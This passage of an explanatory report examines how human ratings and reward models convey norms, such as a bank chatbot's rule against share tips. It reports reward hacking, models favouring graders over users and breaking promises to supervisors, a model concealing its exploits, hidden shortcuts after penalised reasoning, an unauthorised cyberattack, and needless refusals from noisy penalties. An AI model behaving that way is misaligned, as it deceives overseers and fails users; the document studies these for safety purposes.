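Every label in this experiment was correct, because the labels always matched the gold model's preference. Gao and colleagues also show that simple random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising as the reward model's score rose, only more slowly. A decline requires another kind of error, such as errors tied to features that the policy can learn to produce.

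A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the mechanism visible. A model can give three replies, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third reply might be a polished share tip. Applying the standard formula for a fully trained policy with penalty β gives these results:

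| Penalty β | Share of the third reply | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Mild training improves the model because the reward model ranks the two common replies correctly. Stronger training exploits the reward model's one mistake. Reward rises steadily throughout, so the reward column alone does not reveal the problem.

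Not every flawed reward model produces this curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that gives every reply ten points too many still ranks them perfectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and related methods, even though they don't use a separate reward model.

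In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward for a legal reasoning model rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The replies had grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A rater without legal training might well have found them more convincing.

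### How far to train

More ratings allow more training, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's type of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance the developer lets the policy move. Going beyond a distance of about log M risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises log M by only 6% and the achievable gain by about 3%. The same law held when the researchers added random noise to the labels. They didn't test labels that lean one way, and in that case extra data may not help at all.

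Fresh feedback on the current policy's replies also helps, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round does less to slow over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues recommend training several reward models and lowering a reply's score when the models disagree about it. This catches one model's quirks but not a misreading of the financial rule that all the models learned from the same raters.

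Measuring only overall quality can also miss violations of a specific rule. *CriticHack* (2026) found that, in robots trained on a visual reward, overall task success rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. A chatbot could likewise become more accurate and pleasant while giving more share tips, so compliance with the rule needs a separate test.

### Testing for the norm

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking a trained system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts, regardless of the reward model's score. For a single rule, the two tests expose different failures.

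| Test | Example for the financial rule | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | People who took no part in the training ratings, with the rule's author checking a sample | The policy learned the training raters' misreading |
| New situations | Pensions and insurance, if the training prompts were mostly about shares | The policy learned to avoid certain topics or words |
| Deliberate probing | A tester asks for a tip inside a story, or asks again after a refusal | The rule holds only when users are cooperative |
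| Planted borderline cases | "My card charges 22% and my car loan 6%. Which is costing me more?" | The policy draws the line in the wrong place |

Fresh raters need the current instructions and the adjudicated examples, because if they learn the rule from the same faulty tutorial as the first group, they will approve the same mistakes. New test situations should differ in kind from the training situations, so the developer has to set whole topics aside before training. Splitting one pool of prompts at random leaves near copies of the training prompts in the test.

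In the Sparrow project, raters tried to get the agent to break one specific rule at a time, and the same technique works on a finished agent. Testers can practise on a model with a known fault. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of such a model, which exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. Four teams had investigated the original model earlier that year.

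Tests of borderline cases should count needless refusals as well as violations. In the credit-card example, the agent should state that the card charges the higher rate, without saying which debt to repay first.

The developer should keep one set of cases for a final test. Picking the best of twenty versions by their test results is a form of optimisation, so the winner's score will partly reflect luck.

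### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers hold 300 conversations and find no violations. If the agent's true violation rate is v, the chance of a clean result is (1−v)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when v is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. Even with a limit of 1%, an agent that holds a million such conversations could break the rule in 10,000 of them.

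The trials must be independent. Running ten prompts 30 times each gives 300 conversations, but these may be little more informative than ten trials, for which the upper limit on the violation rate is around 26%. The raters must also notice violations. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

Most importantly, the result applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. A test of three hundred polite questions about index funds doesn't show how the agent would respond to a user who insists, or how it would act with access to a savings account. Probing is even harder to summarise as a rate, because whether testers find a failure depends on how inventive they are.

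### Whether the agent follows the rule or the grader

An agent may also behave well in tests because it has learned what graders reward. As long as the grader rewards following the financial rule, an agent that follows the rule will give the same replies as one that does whatever it expects to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

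Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader scored one style of code higher, while users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles were swapped. If each copy then writes in the style its documents say the grader scores higher, the model is following the grader's scoring over users' preferences. The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional EU law.

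They applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

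To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose leanings they already knew. It mostly identified whom each model had learned to please. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The study doesn't show that training on human ratings has this effect. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, and the researchers didn't compare human raters with automatic ones. The evidence of a trend over training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Coding tasks contain unusually clear clues about what earns a reward, such as visible tests, whereas a person's opinion of a reply about savings is harder to predict. That difficulty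 might weaken the effect or push a model towards whatever tends to please people.

The result may still apply to human ratings, because working out what the grader will reward raises a model's score under almost any reward. The grader can be a person or a reward model trained on people's judgments. Training on more ratings won't necessarily remove this habit, since a model that correctly predicts the raters' judgments gets the full reward.

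The rule of three doesn't help here, because 300 clean trials are little evidence of how the agent behaves in conversations it doesn't take for a test. A developer can compare results from obvious tests with a sample of real conversations, checked with suitable privacy safeguards. It could also adapt the two-copy method to the financial rule by training one copy on documents in which raters reward share tips and the company forbids them, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. If the copies give tips according to what raters supposedly reward, the agent has learned to please raters rather than keep the rule. A null result would be weaker evidence, since Højmark and colleagues found that models don't always apply what they learned from the documents.

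## Which norms ratings can and cannot convey

Even if every rater read the financial rule exactly as the company meant it and never made a mistake, their ratings could convey only what a person can judge from the material on the screen, and only what training can turn into a reward. The financial rule is fairly easy on both counts, because a rater can usually quote the sentence that breaks it. Other norms that a bank might set for its chatbot are harder to convey, depending on what a rater has to know to judge them.

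| What a rater has to know | Example | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| One visible act | Don't tell a user which fund to buy | The reply |
| A whole course of action | Get the user's consent before moving money | The full record, in order |
| A pattern across many cases | Explain risks as fully to older users as to younger ones | Many comparable conversations |
| A motive or method | Don't favour a fund because it pays the bank commission | Cases in which only the commission differs |
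| A role or context | Draft recommendations for licensed advisers, but not for the public | The reply, and who will read it |
| Effects on absent people | Don't help a user hide savings from a spouse | The reply, and the spouse's situation |

Raters need the full record to judge whether an agent followed a norm about a course of action, because the order of the steps can break the norm even when each step may look fine alone. For example, an agent breaks a norm of asking for consent before moving money if it moves the money at step 12 and asks at step 15.

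Whether a statement is acceptable can depend on the AI's role. A financial adviser's assistant is allowed to write "I recommend the bond fund" in a draft for the adviser to check, but a public chatbot is not. Raters can apply this norm if they are told the role, but the reward model needs that information too. A reward model trained only on ratings of the public chatbot will also give low scores to the same sentence in the adviser's drafts.

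Raters have more trouble judging how a reply affects people outside the conversation. They hear only from the user, and the harm may come a year later, so their ratings record a guess about it. Some effects also depend on how many people get the same reply. If a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble, a chatbot might tell each worried customer that moving their savings elsewhere would do no harm. A rater could reasonably approve any one of these replies, but a million of them could start a run on the bank.

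For two kinds of pattern, a short proof shows that rewards for single replies can't express the norm, however good the ratings are.

### Treating people alike

Suppose a bank lets its chatbot either answer or decline questions about cryptocurrency, as long as it treats older and younger users the same way. Answering everyone and declining everyone are both acceptable policies, but answering only younger users or only older users is not.

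In standard reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the total of a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and what the agent does in it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a designer cannot express some tasks this way. One of its counterexamples has the same structure as the bank's norm.

Let w be the share of questions that come from younger users. The chatbot's replies don't affect who asks next, so w is fixed. If the chatbot does x for younger users and y for older ones, its average reward is

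$$V(x,y) = w\,r_{\text{young}}(x) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Now add up the two acceptable policies and the two unacceptable ones:

$$V(\text{answer},\text{answer}) + V(\text{decline},\text{decline}) = V(\text{answer},\text{decline}) + V(\text{decline},\text{answer})$$

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four rewards with the same weights. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is a contradiction. Whatever rewards the bank chooses, some unequal policy will score at least as high as one of the equal ones.

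The bank can still get equal treatment by rewarding answers everywhere, which makes "answer everyone" the best policy. But it can't use rewards to allow both answering everyone and refusing everyone while forbidding only a mixture of the two. If raters find both answers and refusals acceptable and score them equally, the reward doesn't stop the chatbot from answering the young and refusing the old.

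To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using tiny artificial environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets aren't norms that anyone holds, so this is weak evidence of how often rewards fail to express real norms. They also gave an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete list of situations, which nobody could write for a chatbot.

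Another of their results is that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment where an agent works and still have no single reward that works in all of them. A bank that trains one model for its website, app and branches may therefore face a problem that it wouldn't have found by checking each on its own.

Raters can convey some of these norms by scoring more than one conversation at once. If a rater sees a younger and an older user's conversations side by side, and the reward is 1 for equal treatment and 0 for unequal, both acceptable policies score 1 and both unacceptable ones score 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) accordingly treats these impossibility results as relative to a fixed description of the agent's situation. Abel and colleagues mention the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which no Markov reward can express if the description includes only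 the agent's position. If it also includes the agent's last move, a penalty for turning is enough.

Chatbot reward models usually score a whole reply together with the conversation before it, so they can already express consistency within one conversation. Consistency between different users' conversations can be scored only if someone puts those conversations side by side. Scoring longer histories also makes learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

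Other norms can fail to fit for different reasons. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also examines tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A modal norm would be, for example, an instruction to make sure the user can withdraw their money at any time, even if they never do.

### Keeping a balance

Suppose the chatbot explains savings plans with short stories about imaginary investors, and the bank wants about half of these investors to be women. No single story can break this norm. If a story features a woman with probability q, and stories about women and men earn rewards r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>m</sub>, the expected reward per story is

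$$q\,r_w + (1-q)\,r_m$$

Expected reward is linear in q. If stories about one gender earn more, the best policy is to write only about that gender. If the rewards are equal, every value of q is equally good. One half is therefore never the only best value, and collecting more ratings of individual stories doesn't change that.

The penalty for straying from the starting policy, which developers normally add anyway, bends the line. With that penalty, the best policy has odds of

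$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\; e^{(r_w-r_m)/\beta}$$

where q<sub>0</sub> is the starting model's share of women and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes about women 20% of the time. Careful raters who find the stories equally good will produce equal rewards, and the share will stay at 20%. To reach half, the bank has to give stories about women a bonus of β ln 4, which is about 0.14 when β is 0.1. If someone later changes β to 0.05 and leaves the bonus alone, the share jumps to 80%. If β is 0.2, the share is only 33%.

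The penalty can produce a balance, but only with tuning, and a topic on which the model starts at 35% needs a different bonus. The bonus is also inaccurate as a record of the raters' views, because they think neither story is better.

Scoring stories in pairs works here too. If a pair earns 1 when one story features a woman and the other a man, and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 2q(1−q). This is 0.32 at the starting share of 20% and peaks at 0.5 when q is one half, so the bank no longer needs to know the model's starting share.

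### Sparrow's stereotypes

Glaese and colleagues, who built Sparrow, distinguish instance harms, which a person can identify in a single example, from distributional harms, which appear only across many examples. Sparrow's rules forbade stereotypes, such as the claim that women don't make good scientists. It could follow that rule perfectly and still rarely mention women when users asked about notable scientists.

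The researchers tested for this with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so the text doesn't contain the answer and the right response is "I don't know". On their bias score, 0 is an even balance and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer. After reinforcement learning, the average score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories, including larger ones for physical appearance, disability and age. On Winogender, a test of whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Yet the same kind of training had made the chatbot much better at keeping its rules. People who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations.

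Much of the increase on BBQ came from the trained model answering more often instead of declining. The score for ambiguous questions depends on both how often the model guesses and which way its guesses lean, so more guessing raises the score even if the lean stays the same. Ratings that favour helpful replies could plausibly have taught the model to guess, though the researchers didn't test this.

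This makes BBQ an imperfect illustration of the proof, because each guess is also an error that a rater could have marked wrong if they knew the text gave no answer. Some of the bias also existed before reinforcement learning. On the harder part of Winobias, another pronoun test, both the original and the trained model were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted the stereotype. The results still show that a model can get better at following a rule about single statements while its answers as a whole become more biased. The developer has to count answers to find this out, which takes little human judgment once the questions exist.

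### How a prohibition becomes a price

A strict prohibition applies no matter how much breaking it would gain. For the savings agent, "never move money without consent" is probably a strict prohibition, because a better return doesn't excuse the transfer. A reward can't easily represent such a prohibition, because it adds everything into one number.

Suppose two replies are equally good except that one breaks a rule, and 90% of the time raters choose the one that keeps it. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the rule-breaking reply 2.2 points lower. A forbidden reply that is 3 points better in warmth and detail then outscores a permitted one, even though raters may have meant that the rule should never be broken. If the raters were unanimous, the best-fitting penalty would grow without limit, but in practice training stops at a finite penalty, which a large enough advantage in other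 qualities can still outweigh.

With a separate penalty for breaking the rule, the developer can choose the price. If replies never differ by more than 10 points in helpfulness, a penalty of 11 should work as a prohibition. But this assumes that raters catch every breach. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If a breach gains g, the penalty is F and the chance of detection is d, breaking the rule pays whenever

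$$g > d \times F$$

If raters catch 60% of breaches, an 11-point penalty lowers the expected reward for a breach by only 6.6 points, so a breach that gains 7 points still increases expected reward.

A larger penalty deters breaches more strongly, but it also discourages allowed explanations, because raters wrongly flag some of them. Suppose raters flag 60% of breaches and 10% of allowed explanations, and each flag subtracts F points. A breach then loses 0.6F on average and an allowed explanation loses 0.1F, so F has to be more than 20 for the difference to outweigh a 10-point gain from the breach. With a penalty that large, an allowed explanation loses more than 2 points on average. If nobody ever flags a refusal, the chatbot will score higher by refusing unless its explanation is worth enough to make up that loss. Enforcing a strict prohibition with noisy verdicts therefore leads to needless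 refusals.

Baum argues that this kind of training favours agents that treat a safety rule as an obstacle, when they should treat it as evidence of what the people who wrote it want. Further training can make matters worse if the agent learns to avoid detection, since d then falls while F stays the same. Better monitoring helps but doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that can tell when it is in safety training may learn to follow the rules only there. Baum offers this as an explanation for an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack involving Hugging Face. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show how strongly they affect real training runs. It concerns monitors in general, but the same calculation applies to human raters.

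Many norms are trade-offs, and these are best expressed as weights against other goals. A norm that replies should be short should not apply when a user needs a long explanation, and comparisons are a good way to find out how much extra length people will accept for how much extra detail. It is a mistake to collect the same kind of data for a norm that isn't supposed to be traded off.

Strict prohibitions also tend to cover things that agents rarely do, which leaves few examples to learn from. If a chatbot breaks a rule once in 10,000 conversations, 50,000 rated conversations will contain about five breaches. Raters who catch 60% of breaches and wrongly flag 1% of everything else will flag three of the five, along with about 500 conversations without a breach, so a reward model trained on these flags would learn mostly from the raters' mistakes.

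Deliberate probing produces more examples of failures, as it did for Sparrow, but only of the kinds that the testers thought of. For an agent with access to real savings, waiting for a natural example means letting the failure happen with real money. Developers can use simulated accounts instead, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

### Judging the method by the written reasoning

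Norms about motives and methods are also hard to convey through ratings. A rater can see that the chatbot recommended the bank's own fund but not whether the commission influenced the recommendation. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so letting raters read this text and mark down bad reasons may seem like a solution.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google that suggests what could go wrong. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

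According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, so the model appears to have taken more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The 61% figure refers to how often shortcut-related terms appeared. It can't mean that the model stopped mentioning 61% of the shortcuts it would previously have disclosed, because at the end of the run it still mentioned nearly two thirds of those it took.

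This penalty was applied in a small training run that didn't feed into any released model, and no human raters took part. But raters who lower scores because of what they read in a model's reasoning would also give it an incentive to change that text. If a model learns that writing "this fund pays us more" lowers its score, it can either stop considering the commission or stop writing about it, and it gets the same rating either way.

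A matched-pair test of the supposed motive is safer because it leaves the reasoning alone. No single conversation would reveal the commission's influence, so the bank can run the same 100 requests twice, with the commission on its own fund set to zero the second time. If the chatbot recommends that fund in 40 cases with the commission and 15 without it, the commission is influencing the choice, whatever the reasoning contains.

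### Preferences or norms as the target

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" view that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. It argues that the system should instead follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

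Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. One reason is that preferences depend on context and change over time. Someone using a bank's assistant may want a share tip on Monday and regret it on Friday, and a system that serves preferences has to decide which of the two to satisfy, whereas the assistant's role is the same on both days. Another reason is that a reward function needs an exchange rate between all values, and people may not have one. Someone deciding whether to lend their savings to a brother may refuse to weigh the money against the relationship, but a reward function has to include that weighting.

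Raters can judge whether an answer breaks a norm without reporting their own tastes. A football referee can award a penalty against the team they support, and a rater who loves share tips can still mark one as a breach. Sparrow's raters gave verdicts of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that RLHF raters often judge by criteria supplied by the developer, but object that developers then mix up judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. Human ratings can therefore convey more than preferences, but this doesn't justify the usual way of training on them. If verdicts and preferences are combined into one reward, the agent can again make up for breaking the norm by giving answers that raters like.

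The reply also depends on someone having already settled the norm. Raters can't apply the standard of a good assistant if nobody has decided, for example, whether a good assistant warns a user about a bad investment they didn't ask about. People with different values will want different answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. How agents trained on role-based norms compare with agents trained on preferences is a separate question that would require experiments.

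*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) approaches norms through economics and law. A complete contract would state what the person doing the work receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, for example, does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and some things are hard to describe or verify. Reward design has the same problems, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

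Incomplete contracts still work because other norms, from courts and customs, fill the gaps. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room for a reward, and one day a vase stands in its way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person paid by the box would walk around it, even if their contract didn't mention vases, because they know they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

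Adding a rule to protect vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured people, nobody cares about a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult the surrounding norms as people do, rather than machines with one community's norms built in. They think building those norms in is as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

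Economists have shown that when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a developer who rewards the norms that raters can check in a single reply may weaken the norms that they can't. It can therefore be better to reward the measurable parts less strongly.

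Language models have partly changed this since 2018. A current model has been trained on text about many norms and will readily answer that a mover should avoid the vase. But Baum points out that general-purpose models may show a good understanding of safety rules when asked about them and still fail to apply them during a task. The model also doesn't face dismissal or a bill for the damage, which help make the unwritten terms effective for people.

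### What can supplement ratings

| Supplement | What it adds | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Reasons, priorities, and norms about many cases at once | How the text applies to a new case |
| Formal constraint on actions | A limit that a higher reward can't buy off | Which events count as the forbidden action |
| Norm-based reward | A separate score for each norm | The verdicts behind the score, and how to use it |
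| Institutional rules | Audits, complaints and appeals after release | Each complaint, and whether the norm should change |

A specification can state in one sentence that the chatbot must treat older and younger users alike, a norm that separate ratings of single replies couldn't convey. It can also explain why, so a reader can work out what to do in a case nobody foresaw. The stated norm has an effect only if the model or its graders use it, and they may interpret an unclear specification differently.

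Formal constraints come in a weaker and a stronger form. In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit:

$$\text{maximise: average reward} \quad \text{subject to: average violations} \le c$$

The usual methods raise the penalty until the agent stays within the limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess how large it should be. But the limit covers only violations that someone detects, and it permits some of those unless c is zero.

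The stronger form puts the limit outside the policy. Software can block any transfer that has no user confirmation in the log, whatever the agent learned in training. For rules about order, programmers can use temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "no transfer before a confirmation". They can also use a reward machine, a small program that tracks which stages the agent has completed and bases the reward on them, which supplies the memory that a Markov reward lacks. Abel and colleagues note that many of these ways of stating a task are more general than the ones they analysed.

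This works for transfers because a transfer is a definite event in a computer system. No program can recognise financial advice with the same certainty. Even with transfers, an agent might ask "Shall I tidy things up?" and record the user's "yes" as a confirmation. The software would then allow the transfer, and a person would have to decide whether the user had consented to it.

A norm-based reward, such as Sparrow's separate rule model, scores compliance with a norm separately from what people like. The developer can apply a threshold to this score instead of adding it to the total reward. Suppose the model writes eight candidate replies and the rule model estimates how likely each is to break the financial rule. The developer discards every reply above 5%, however appealing it is, and sends the most helpful of the rest. The rule model's estimates still depend on raters' verdicts, though,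 and someone has to choose the 5% threshold.

Institutional rules cover norms that the other three handle badly. An auditor can compare thousands of the bank's conversations with older and younger customers each quarter. A complaints office can hear from the spouse, whom no rater ever met, and can order a change to the rule as well as compensation. The office does what courts do for incomplete contracts and needs similar powers, including access to the records and authority over the company. But it helps only after the harm, and only if people know they have something to complain about, which a spouse who never learns that the savings existed does not.
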